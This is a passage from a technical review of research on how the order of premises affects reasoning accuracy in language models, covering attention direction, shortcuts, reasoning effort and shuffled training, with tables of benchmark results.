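| Llama 3.1 405B | 98% | 93% | 91% |

The two weakest models did little better than guessing when told to work top-down. Among the stronger models, direction had no consistent effect. GPT-4 did 4 points better top-down and Llama did 5 points better bottom-up, and the test had enough questions that neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

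A model may not follow the strategy it is given. McGinness and Baumgartner checked whether the steps appeared in the required order and found that most models followed the bottom-up instructions best. Claude 3 Opus usually wrote down the rules before the facts, so its solutions failed the check for bottom-up reasoning even though 97% of its answers were right. The scores therefore measure the effect of the instructions, not necessarily the accuracy of each kind of search.

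The best models now do too well on these problems for the scores to distinguish them. In a follow-up, *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) report near-perfect scores for two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Long proofs in Prolog

Reasoning models still fail on much larger problems. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) presents a test written in Prolog, a programming language whose interpreter answers questions by backward search. In one of its small examples, the question is whether Alice may use a company's HR portal. She needs security training and approval for the portal. Approval requires that she is verified, which requires a background check, which requires a confirmed identity.

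The full test has 2,400 questions, half of them provable. The depth of a question is the number of rules on the longest path from the goal to a fact, and ranges from 0 to 22. Each goal has only one rule that could prove it, so a solver never has to choose between rules. But most rules have several conditions, so the proof branches, and its size grows much faster than its depth:

| Depth | Rules | Goals to prove | Length of the program in tokens |
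|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 21 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 229 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,557 | 17,059 |
| 22 | 2,425 | 5,604 | 62,071 |

These figures are medians. The number of goals comes from the published traces of a Prolog interpreter, which solved even the largest problems in about half a second.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026. They limited output to 64,000 tokens for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, and to 82,000 for Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. All eight did almost perfectly on the shallowest problems, but most approached the chance level of 50% beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16 and 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well up to depth 12, but its accuracy then fell sharply and was near chance at depth 22.

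The paper concludes that the models have not learned a robust form of backward chaining. But the models were asked only whether the query can be proved, without being told which direction to work in, and there is no forward version for comparison. In one published solution, an earlier Qwen model does work back from the query. In other solutions, the models may have searched forward or switched directions. The program also shuffles the rules and facts, so the test doesn't measure a premise-order effect either.

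As the problems grew, many models answered "unprovable" more often. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave that answer for 97 of the 100 provable queries and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones, for an accuracy of about 47%. Al-Negheimish and colleagues interpret this as the models giving up when the proof becomes too long.

Simple oversights could produce the same pattern. A provable query at depth 10 has about 229 goals, and overlooking the support for any one of them makes the query look unprovable. If a model handled each goal correctly 99.7% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would complete only half of these proofs. On an unprovable query, the same mistake leaves the final answer correct. GPT-5.5's summaries of its reasoning fit this explanation. When it wrongly rejected a query, it typically began the proof correctly and then said that a fact or rule was missing when it was present.

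The models also failed to justify many of their correct rejections. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 queries at depth 22, but identified the missing fact in only 34 of them. In 21 others it described a provable statement as unprovable, and in the rest it gave a vague explanation or none. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the missing fact in only 11% of its correct rejections.

The Qwen3.5 models often reached their output limit before answering, even at depth 10. But GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth, well below their limit. At depth 22, that is less than four tokens for each goal in a provable query, too few to write out the whole proof, so these models must have skipped steps or stopped early.

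Longer proofs came with longer programs, so the researchers ran another test to separate their effects. They gave the three Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro programs of about 2,600 tokens and asked questions of different depths about each. Average accuracy fell from 85.5% at depth 0, where a question only requires finding one fact, to 68.3% at depth 10, so depth mattered even when the length stayed the same. Length also mattered, since the same models had answered 99.1% of depth-0 questions correctly when the program was about 130 tokens long.

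## Why the order of the text affects the answer

Changing the order of the premises does not change the proof or the arithmetic, so any change in accuracy must come from how a model reads the text or writes its answer. Researchers have suggested three main causes. Models may tend to discuss information in the order given. Their design may stop them from revising their interpretation of an early premise after reading a later one. They may also have learned shortcuts that work better for some orders than others.

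### The habit of following the text

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Verbalization*, propose that models tend to use facts in the order they appear. Models learn from human writing, where answers usually follow the order of the question. This tendency does little harm unless a problem needs its facts in a different order. The idea fits the problem about Thomas's lost bills, where the incorrect solution followed the sentences in order.

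Zhou and colleagues began with Befunge, a deliberately awkward programming language in which arrows tell the computer whether to read a program rightward or leftward. Befunge is rare online, so GPT-4o was unlikely to have memorized the answers. Two of the examples are:

- `>"foo",,,@`, which prints "oof"
- `<@,,"bar"`, which prints "ba"

Letters between quotation marks go onto a pile one at a time. Each comma prints the letter on top of the pile, and @ ends the program. The first program piles up f, o and o, then prints them from the top down. In the second program, the arrow sends the computer off the left edge and round to the right-hand end. The computer piles up r, a and b, then prints b and a.

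GPT-4o had to predict the output of five kinds of programs, with 200 programs of each kind. It did best when the computer read only from left to right, and its accuracy fell sharply when the computer started from the right-hand end or went over the program several times. Adding solved examples to the prompt helped, possibly because GPT-4o could copy from similar programs.

The leftward example prints its letters in the order they appear in the text, while the rightward one prints them in reverse, so difficulty spelling backward doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's trouble with leftward programs. But leftward programs also use the rule about going round the edge, so they differ from rightward programs in more than the direction of reading.

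The researchers then tested ordinary mathematics problems from GSM8K, AIME and MATH, a set of competition problems. They chose problems that had at least three key facts and did not already present them in the order of the solution. GPT-4o listed the facts in the order a correct solution used them, then rewrote each problem with the facts in that order or in exact reverse. For the rewriting, the researchers gave it the list but not the solution. The tested models attempted each version up to 15 times.

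Putting the facts in solution order made every model more likely to get most of its attempts right. On AIME, it also let models solve some problems they had otherwise failed on every attempt. Reversing the facts had a weaker effect. It usually lowered accuracy a little, but GPT-4o on AIME and GPT-3.5-turbo on MATH did slightly better on the reversed problems than on the originals.

If models simply followed the order of the text, a full reversal should have hurt performance the most. The choice of problems may partly explain why its effect was weak, because the originals were already out of order. Solution order may also help for another reason, which is that it reveals which fact to use first, and working that out is part of solving a competition problem. The model that rewrote the problems was not given the solution, but it followed a list that came from one.

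Zhou and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 with output limits of 256 and 512 tokens on MATH, and 2,048 and 4,096 on AIME. At each limit, the model was most likely to solve a problem at least once when the facts were in solution order, and least likely when they were reversed. The differences in how often it got most attempts right were marginal. Solution order did not help more at tighter limits, although the researchers had expected it to. If a bad order only made the model write more to sort out the facts, a tight limit should have made the effect of order more visible. However, 256 tokens may be too few for R1 to finish many problems in any order.

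### Flexible ordering and leaderboard rank

To measure the habit, Zhou and colleagues generated problems that look like mathematics but mean nothing, using words from the cartoon series *Rick and Morty*, such as finding the "glem of drawing fleeb or chumble". They compared the order of these words in the problem with their order in each model's response. The score is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. A score of 0 means that the response used the words in the same order as the problem.

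Average scores over 300 problems ranged from 0.425 for Mixtral 8x7B to 0.788 for a reasoning version of Qwen3. Across twelve models, higher scores correlated with better positions on LMArena, a public leaderboard, in both maths and coding, with a correlation of about 0.87.

Such a correlation can't show that following the order of the text causes poor reasoning. Newer training methods could both improve reasoning and change how models write, or good reasoning could itself lead a model to depart from the order of the text. The nonsense problems also have no correct order, so the scores don't measure whether a model departs from the text when that would help. The correlation has exceptions too, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored only 0.559, lower than four models that it far outranked in maths.

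The score also rises when a model repeats terms. Suppose a problem mentions *a*, *b* and *c* in that order. A response that mentions them as *c*, *b*, *a* scores 2/3. So does one that mentions them as *a*, *a*, *a*, *b*, *b*, *b*, *c*, *c*, *c*, which keeps the original order. Reasoning models write long responses and may repeat terms often, which could give them high scores without any reordering.

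Zhou and colleagues argue that dividing by length deals with this problem, but in their own example, a response that mentions each of three terms twice in the original order scores 0.5, which is higher than Mixtral's average. They add that the pattern holds among reasoning models alone, but the twelve models seem to include only three of these. Of those three, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks one place above DeepSeek-R1 in maths despite a lower score, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

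DeepSeek-R1 also associated several of the supposedly meaningless words with the series they came from, and it added "schleem", which was not in the problem. This made the model appear more flexible for a reason unrelated to reasoning.

A more direct test would change the habit and see whether accuracy improves. Zhou and colleagues asked three open models to put the facts in solution order before solving each problem. On MATH, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 29.6% to 24.1% for Mixtral, and stayed at 59.3% for Gemma 3. These figures are all consistent with a test set of only 54 problems, which would mean that Llama solved two more problems, Mixtral three fewer, and Gemma the same number. Fine-tuning on 1,000 out-of-order problems from each set helped Llama but not the other two.

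The researchers suggest that the original order of the facts has already shaped a model's internal representation of the problem by the time the model starts to rewrite them. If so, the order in which the model reads the facts would affect its answer independently of the order in which it writes them.

### Why a model can't revise an early premise

Attention is the operation that carries information between positions in a text. In most language models, it carries information only from earlier positions to later ones. The table shows how this affects the three premises A, "if A then B" and "if B then C".

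| Position | Forward order | What the model can record there | Backward order | What the model can record there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A is true | A | If B then C | The rule alone |
| 2 | If A then B | B | If A then B | A would give B, and so C |
| 3 | If B then C | C | A is true | B and C |

In forward order, the model can record a new result at each premise and use it at the next. In backward order, it can record only the rule itself at "if B then C", and later text cannot change what it recorded there.

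When the model reaches "A is true", it can still look back at the first two premises and derive B, then C. But it has to retrieve the rules after reading past them, instead of marking each one as satisfied at the rule's own position. A model may have learned one of these procedures better than the other.

A chain of thought helps because each step the model writes comes after all three premises and can draw on them. This works even though the model's representation of the early premise doesn't change.

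Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, found a large effect of one-way attention in reading comprehension. They gave 21 models a passage, a question and four possible answers. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last, which was hardly better than with no passage at all. When the passage comes last, the models process the possible answers before any of the evidence.

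Several results support this explanation. When Ok and Lee put the passage first but blocked attention from the possible answers to the passage, accuracy fell to 42.5%. When they put the passage last but repeated the possible answers after it, accuracy rose by 8.2 points. Copying the internal representations of the answers from the passage-first prompt into the passage-last prompt raised accuracy by 6 points. In Flan-T5, a family of models that read the prompt with two-way attention, the gap between the two orders was only 2.3 points.

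Ok and Lee also considered whether models were more used to seeing the passage first. They compared nine models before and after training to follow instructions, and the gap was nearly the same. Showing the models five examples with the passage last raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Instruction training is therefore an unlikely cause, but the cause could still be habits from the earlier training on general text, which both versions of each model share.

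Chain of thought roughly halved the gap, to 7.5 points, but this is weaker support than it appears, because the gap narrowed only because accuracy fell more in the better arrangement. Accuracy fell to 58.1% when the passage came first and to 50.6% when it came last. Ok and Lee caution that they scored these responses differently, so the absolute figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

That experiment moves the evidence relative to the question, whereas tests of premise order usually leave the question at the end and rearrange the evidence. In those tests, the model can attend to every premise when it processes the question, whatever their order, so one-way attention could be much less of a limitation.

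### Repeating the text and reading in both directions

Repeating a prompt partly works around one-way attention, because the second copy can draw on all of the first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that repetition improved results in 47 of 70 tests of popular models without reasoning, and worsened them in none. With reasoning on, it made little or no difference. Reasoning models often repeat parts of the request on their own.

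Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models*, proved that *k* copies of a text with *k* needed documents contain those documents in every possible order. For example, three copies of C, B, A give:

C, B, **A**, C, **B**, A, **C**, B, A

The letters in bold are in the order A, B, C. The same principle applies to a reader who goes down a reversed list of rules several times and gets one new result on each pass. On an artificial task that gives information in reverse order, repetition raised accuracy by up to 70 points.

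Yu and colleagues also tried every order of the documents needed to answer a question. Scores for the best and worst orders differed by as much as 26 points out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. But they chose the best and worst orders by how probable each made the correct answer for that model, so this difference overstates the effect of a typical change of order.

Repeating the text can't show whether order matters because of one-way attention or because models habitually follow the text's order, since a second copy also gives a model with that habit a better sequence to follow. Changing the direction of attention is a better test. Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, did this using questions that require facts from two to four documents, mixed in with irrelevant ones. They fine-tuned eight Qwen and Llama models once with one-way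 attention and once with two-way attention within the prompt. In their results, the direction gap averaged 4.3 points for the one-way models and 1.6 points for the two-way models. Two-way attention also raised overall accuracy, for example from 58.1% to 63.0% for Qwen2.5 7B.

One-way attention therefore seems to cause part of the gap, but other results from the same study fit this explanation less well. The Flan-T5 models already read in both directions, yet they scored about 3 points higher on average with forward order. Huang and colleagues suspect that Flan-T5's training data is the cause, because other models of the same general design did not show this pattern. Before fine-tuning, the one-way Qwen and Llama models did not consistently score higher with forward order, though many of them answered so few questions correctly that a difference would have been hard to detect.

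The preference for forward order appeared after fine-tuning on documents in no particular order. The average Kendall tau between the training order and the order of the reasoning was 0.0016, so the models did not learn the preference from a regular order in that training set.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, offers a reason why one-way attention makes some orders harder to learn. The task uses a network of several arms that spread out from one starting point. A small model is given all the links and the far end of one arm, and has to write out that arm from the start. The only real choice is which arm to enter, and to make that choice the model has to trace the arm back from its far end.

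Models did no better than guessing when the links were in random order. Frydenlund explains that they have to learn two rules for passing information along an arm, one for when the link from *u* to *v* comes before the link from *v* to *w* and one for when it comes after. Models could learn the task when each arm's links were in order from the start outward, even if links from other arms came between them.

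Forward order helped here even though the search ran backward, so the best order for the text need not match the direction of the search. This complicates Chen and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-4-turbo coped with reversed rules by searching backward. But several other changes, such as training on networks of different sizes, let models learn the task with the links still shuffled, despite one-way attention.

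The test closest to the logic problems comes from Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*. They trained eight-layer models from scratch on facts and rules with one to three conditions, and let some of the models attend in both directions within the problem. The main comparison used problems with proofs up to six steps deep, made by a different generator than the training problems. On average, two-way attention added 8.4 points when the models answered directly and 6.0 points when they wrote a chain of thought. The margins of error were wide, at 7.1 and 4.9 points.

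Models with two-way attention invented fewer steps and missed fewer. Invented facts were also PaLM 2-L's most common error on Chen and colleagues' reordered proofs. Two-way attention helped even when the models used a chain of thought, which suggests that writing out the steps did not fully make up for one-way reading, at least in these small models.

Vompa and Tammet always shuffled the rules, however, so their results don't show how accuracy differs between forward and backward order. Two-way attention could help equally in every order. Someone could test this by giving the same trained models each problem in both orders and comparing the accuracy gap under the two kinds of attention.

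### Learned shortcuts

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, asked what a model learns when all its training problems are in forward order, and what it learns when they are not. They trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions. A three-step problem might be *a* = 6 + 2, *b* = *a* − 3, *c* = 4 + *b*, with *c* as the unknown. The model had to answer without writing any intermediate steps, which is called implicit reasoning.

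After training on forward problems of up to five steps, the model solved 100% of new problems of those lengths, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems.

The model seemed to work through the steps one by one. Lin and colleagues changed the early numbers in a problem and traced which internal states affected the answer. If an intermediate result stayed the same, the effect of the change faded soon after that step, as expected if the model stored the result and used it from then on. They also limited how far back each position could attend. When positions could attend only to the current step, the model could no longer solve the problems. Accuracy recovered quickly once they could attend to part of the previous step.

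In a forward problem, the variable in each equation is the result of the equation before it. The model can therefore use the last result without checking the variable's name, but this works only if the equations stay in that order.

Lin and colleagues then trained a model on problems in mixed orders. It solved every two-step problem, but only 43% of five-step problems in forward order, 38% in backward order and 37% in random order. It failed mostly on problems with equations that subtract a variable. In forward order, it solved 92% of five-step problems with no such equation, 20% of those with one, and 4% of those with two.

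The researchers conclude that the model had learned to string the numbers together. In the example above, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 gives the right answer, 9, without working out *a* or *b*. The order makes no difference to the sum, since 4 − 3 + 6 + 2 is also 9. But if the second equation is *b* = 3 − *a*, the solver has to subtract both numbers in *a*. The correct calculation is then 4 + 3 − 6 − 2 = −1, and a model that keeps the original signs gets it wrong. (The researchers used arithmetic that wraps round at 23, so the answer would be 22.)

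Lin and colleagues say that premise order had little effect on models trained in this way, which is true of the small model but not of a larger GPT-2 that had already been trained on ordinary text. The table gives the larger model's accuracy on five-step problems after different amounts of further training. A template is a pattern of calculations that the researchers fill with different variable names.

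| Five-step templates in training | Variables subtracted | Forward | Backward | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 3 | 97% | 6% | 35% |
| 50,000 | 3 | 89% | 85% | 70% |
| 500,000 | 3 | 92% | 90% | 81% |
| 25,000 | 4 | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| 50,000 | 4 | 25% | 24% | 26% |
| 500,000 | 4 | 47% | 44% | 44% |

With three variables subtracted, the direction gap was 91 points after training on the smallest set and 4 points after training on twice as many templates. The model had one-way attention in both cases. So one-way attention alone can't determine the size of the gap, which also depends on what the model has learned to do with the text.

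The researchers argue that more data does not fix the underlying fault, since the model still fails most problems in which every possible variable is subtracted. But more data raised its accuracy on those problems from 5% to 47% in forward order, so the fault became much less severe.

Large models from 2024 had the same weakness. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B had to solve three-step problems and give only the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to about 30% when two variables were subtracted. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, so the number of steps can't explain the drop.

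Rewriting the equations as sentences about apples gave similar results:

| Model | Variables subtracted | Forward | Backward | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 47% | 33% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 28% | 21% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 98% | 91% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 79% | 67% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 35% | 5% | 20% |

Subtraction affected Claude's accuracy more than order did, but order also had an effect. The accuracy gap between forward and backward order was 7 points with no subtracted variables and 30 points with two. A shortcut that only strings the numbers together would give the same answer in every order, so it can't explain this gap. Claude may have tried to follow the steps on some problems and succeeded more often when they were in forward order. The researchers could inspect GPT-2's internal states but not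 Claude's, so the only evidence about Claude is its pattern of right and wrong answers.

These results apply to models that answer immediately. A model that writes "*a* = 8" before continuing does not need to string the numbers together.

### What small models do internally

A model may search internally in one direction and write its answer in another. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model to find paths through 16-point trees, networks in which each point except the starting point (the root) has exactly one parent. Given a list of links, the root and a goal, the model had to write the path from the root to the goal. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

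The model wrote the path forward but found it by searching backward from the goal. In the first layer, it combined the two ends of each link. It then found the goal's parent, then the parent's parent, moving up one link per layer. To check this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced part of the model's internal state with the matching part from a different tree that had the same point at the same distance above the goal. If this account was right, the swap should not hurt performance. The model performed nearly as well as before on paths of up to five links, the most that its remaining five layers could cover.

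Backward search suits this task because each point has only one parent, so the solver never has to choose between routes on the way up. On longer paths, the model also worked backward from several other points at once and joined the pieces. When that was not enough, it used a rough rule that favours points from which the path can continue.

The model climbs from the goal towards the root only at the end of the text, where it can see every link. In principle, the search therefore works for links in any order, even with one-way attention. The training lists were shuffled, which would have encouraged this method. But Brinkmann and colleagues analysed the model only on lists in backward order, from the ends of the branches to the root. They report that early checks on other orders suggested similar mechanisms with small variations.

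Vompa and Tammet point out that a model can combine rules before establishing which facts are true, so some models may not search purely forward or purely backward. From "if A then B", "if B then C", "if C then D" and "if D then E", a model can derive "if A then C" and "if C then E" in one round, and "if A then E" in the next, which takes two rounds instead of four steps. When each rule had one condition, their model's internal evidence for the answer became clear after roughly the number of layers this method needs. With three conditions per rule, it took about one layer per step, as forward search would. They conclude that the model may not have learned any single textbook procedure.

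Tao studied how models represent the order itself. Tao gave each model 100 function problems, each in the same 50 orders, and averaged the model's internal states over all 100 problems for each order. Tao measured distinctness as the variation between these averages divided by the variation among problems in the same order. A high value means the model's internal state depends strongly on the order.

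Tao found that more accurate models keep the premise orders more distinct, which is surprising because the order does not change the correct answer. After Tao controlled for model size, the correlation was clear only on two-step problems, where it was 0.82 with four distractor chains and 0.65 with seven.

A possible reason is that a model has to track where each rule is to look it up. Each of the 50 orders puts the needed rules in the same places in every problem, so a model that registers those places well would also distinguish the orders. Tao notes that the measure may simply reflect position in the text, and that the correlation does not show that representing the order improves reasoning. The accuracy figures are also averages over all 50 orders, so they show which models solved more problems but not which models' answers changed least when the order changed.

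## What longer reasoning and training change

Chen and colleagues left remedies for the premise-order effect to future work. Since then, researchers have let models reason for longer, trained them on shuffled problems, and sorted the premises beforehand. Training on shuffled problems has closed the direction gap in small models. The evidence on longer reasoning is less direct, because much of it compares one shuffled order with another.

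### Two versions of the same problem

In the original version of Jiang and Zhai's line-of-people problems, every premise puts one person "in front of" a neighbour. The altered version uses "behind" in some premises and lists them all in a new order. A line of four might look like this:

| Original | Altered |
|---|---|
| Bob is in front of Cara. | Cara is in front of Dan. |
| Cara is in front of Dan. | Bob is behind Amy. |
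| Amy is in front of Bob. | Bob is in front of Cara. |
| Is Amy in front of Dan? | Is Amy in front of Dan? |

Jiang and Zhai used nine line lengths, from 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of versions at each length. They shuffled the premises in both versions, so neither is in forward order and the results don't measure a direction gap.

The paper's sample prompt, about a line of eight people, mistakenly puts Mark behind Donna instead of Donna behind Mark, so the question has no definite answer. The test still seems sound, since GPT-4.1 answered 98.5% of the altered problems of that length correctly.

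GPT-5-mini's average scores were similar, but in about 33% of pairs it got exactly one answer right. A model's output is partly random, so an answer can change even when the prompt does not. When Jiang and Zhai sent GPT-5-mini the original prompts again, about 25% of its answers changed. Altering the problem therefore added only about 8 percentage points to the variation from a rerun.

Consistent answers can also come from a habit of saying "yes". A model that says "yes" 90% of the time, whatever the problem, will give the same answer to both versions 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Jiang and Zhai correct for this with the formula

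κ = (ι − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

where ι is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected from how often the model says "yes". Complete agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than expected gives 0. In one run with lines of 8 to 32 people, Qwen3.5-9B gave the same answer to both versions in at least 91% of pairs. It was right only about half the time, because it said "yes" to almost everything.

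### Reshuffling and rewording

Jiang and Zhai also tested the two changes separately. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 answered without a chain of thought and scored 93.1% and 94.1% on the original versions. "Same answer" in the table is the share of answers that matched the model's answer to the original.

| Change to the original | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 same answer | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
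| None (same prompt again) | 93.4% | 96.4% | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| Premises reshuffled | 93.2% | 92.6% | 93.6% | 91.1% |
| Half the premises reworded | 90.3% | 89.9% | 84.8% | 85.5% |
| All premises reworded | 84.1% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 81.4% |
| All reworded and reshuffled | 84.1% | 79.7% | 82.9% | 81.2% |

Reshuffling alone barely changed accuracy, but this is weak evidence that order doesn't matter. The original order was already random, so reshuffling just gives another random order. Average accuracy should stay about the same even if some orders are much harder than others.

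The "same answer" columns are more informative. Resending the same prompt changed 3.6% of GPT-4.1's answers, and reshuffling it changed 7.4%. For GPT-5, the figures were 6.3% and 8.9%. With about 1,800 problems, neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Order therefore affected some answers, but only about 3 or 4 in 100 more than resending the prompt did.

Rewording every premise lowered accuracy by 9.1 points more than reshuffling alone for GPT-4.1, and by 11.2 points more for GPT-5. Once all the premises were reworded, reshuffling them as well made almost no difference. Wording mattered even when the premises didn't mix "in front of" and "behind". When the same lines ran from left to right instead of front to back, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of these questions, although "yes" was correct for only half.

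A second test changed the order within each sentence. It used made-up words and wrote each rule in two ways, "If *a* and *b*, then *c*" and "*c* holds whenever *a* and *b* hold", while keeping the rules in the same order. Average accuracy differed by less than two points between the two wordings for each of eight models, but the models got exactly one of the two versions right in 18% to 32% of pairs. Jiang and Zhai did not run the same prompt twice in this test, so some or all of those changes could be random. When answering directly, all eight models scored within four points of guessing on the original wording of problems with 32 rules.

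Measuring a direction gap requires at least one version in forward order. Tao's function problems include one, since one of the 50 orders puts the needed rules first and in forward order, but Tao reports only the average over all 50. Comparing that order with the other 49 would show whether it helped, although part of any advantage could come from having the needed rules ahead of the distractors.

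### How much reasoning the model does

OpenAI lets users set how much GPT-5.4 reasons before it answers. Jiang and Zhai ran the ordering task at four settings, then tried lines of 2,048 people.

| People in line | Effort | Original | Altered | Same answer | Reasoning tokens (original / altered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1,024 | None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% | 0 / 0 |
| 4 to 1,024 | Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 1,014 / 1,545 |
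| 4 to 1,024 | Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 1,641 / 2,718 |
| 4 to 1,024 | High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2,052 / 3,455 |
| 2,048 | None | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 0 / 0 |
| 2,048 | Low | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% | 3,623 / 910 |
| 2,048 | Medium | 85.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% | 10,230 / 7,412 |
| 2,048 | High | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% | 15,130 / 16,641 |

On lines of up to 1,024 people, reasoning removed almost all the inconsistency. At medium effort, 1.6% of answers differed between the two versions, compared with 1.2% when the researchers sent the same prompt twice.

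These results combine changes in order and wording, and a model could use the shortcut of looking only for the premise about a person at the end of the line. High accuracy therefore does not show that GPT-5.4 connected hundreds of premises in an awkward order. o1-preview did better on backward chains than on forward ones, which is more direct evidence about direction.

In the altered versions of the shorter lines, the premises with "behind" always came from the back of the line, so the wording may also have been a clue to roughly where each pair stood. When Jiang and Zhai spread the reworded premises evenly along the line, GPT-5.4's accuracy without reasoning fell from 82.6% to 74.9%. This explains why the model had seemed to do better on the altered version.

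In the test with 2,048 people, the researchers reworded each premise with a probability of one half, regardless of its position in the line. This test therefore both removed the clue and doubled the length. At high effort, accuracy fell to 65% on the altered version but was still 94% on the original, so length alone does not explain the drop. It could come from the loss of the clue, or from that loss combined with the greater length. Testing high effort on lines of 1,024 with evenly spread rewording would help separate these causes.

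GPT-5.4's errors at 2,048 and high effort were also lopsided. The scores imply that it solved about 62 of the 200 problems only in the original version and about 4 only in the altered one. Random variation should produce similar numbers in each direction, as it nearly did for GPT-5-mini. None of the answers hit the token limit, so the errors were not caused by a lack of space.

At low effort, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions 82.5% of the time but did little better than guessing on the altered one. The corrected agreement was 0.05, which implies that about 90% of its answers were the same word. It wrote 910 tokens of reasoning for the altered version, about a quarter as many as for the original, which suggests that it often stopped reasoning early.

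Other models can run out of tokens on an awkward version of a problem. Jiang and Zhai gave Qwen3.5-27B a limit of 24,000 tokens with its reasoning switched on. In both versions, at least 99.6% of the answers it finished were right. When unfinished answers counted as wrong, it scored 87.0% on the original version and 79.1% on the altered one, because it failed to finish about 13% and 21% of the problems, respectively. Under tight limits, DeepSeek-R1 had also been less likely to solve problems when their facts were reversed.

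Once a model has written out its reasoning, the order of the lines seems to matter much less than the order of the premises did. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of finished chains of thought and had models extract the answers. The original line order contributed almost nothing. Even with every word in the chain scrambled, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 89.7% of problems from the AIME 2025 competition correctly. A finished chain already contains the results of the calculations, so the model has far less left to derive than when it first reads the premises.

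### Reasoning models and contradictory premises

Es-sebbani and colleagues compared an organized order of premises with a shuffled one in four reasoning models: Phi-4-reasoning, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each premise has the form "Either A is true or B is false (or both)". If a model answers that all the premises can be true together, it must also give truth values that make them true.

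The problems come in four families, each with its own way of building the list of premises. In one family, the premises form a loop that leads to a contradiction. Written as rules, a small example is:

- If A then B.
- If B then not A.
- If not A then C.
- If C then A.

If A is true, the first two rules imply that it is false, and if A is false, the last two imply that it is true, so the four premises can't all be true. They are in forward order here because each rule starts from the result of the one before. When they are shuffled, the solver has to search for the next rule.

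Premise order made a statistically significant difference in all four problem families. The evidence was weakest for the loops (p = 0.035, compared with p < 0.003 for the others), even though their original order most clearly follows a chain of reasoning. Some models may have solved too few loop problems for a change of order to lower their accuracy much. On loops of 75 premises, Phi-4-reasoning solved only 1.7% of the problems and Phi-4-reasoning-plus solved none. The researchers plot the differences between the two orders but do not give their size in percentage points.

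In another family of problems, pairs of premises fix the value of one statement. "A is true or X is true" and "A is true or X is false" together imply that A is true, whatever X is. This is easy to see when the premises are adjacent, but shuffling separates them. In a related test with repeated premises, shuffling problems from this family made the models less accurate.

Shuffling the premises helped in the family where pairs of premises make two statements equivalent or opposite. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that groups of related premises had led the models to settle on a wrong structure too early. But they also report that all the models correctly identified the equivalences when the premises were in their original order, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

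In the family of problems where a single premise links two groups, moving that premise earlier or later made no significant difference. Many of the models first restated the problem as an unordered set of conditions, so they did not depend on where the link appeared.

Output limits complicate these results. Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached its limit of 16,384 tokens on 30.5% of problems across the study, and Phi-4-reasoning on 14.9%. The researchers counted these answers as wrong, so an awkward order could lower these models' accuracy just by making them write more. This is less likely for the other two models, which reached their limits on at most 1.3% of problems.

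### Training on shuffled problems

Training can both create and remove a direction gap. In *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on generated arithmetic problems. A problem might give *a* = 4 and *b* = 3, define *c* as *a* + *b* and *d* as *c* squared, and ask for *d*. The training problems needed two or three steps, and the test problems needed one to four.

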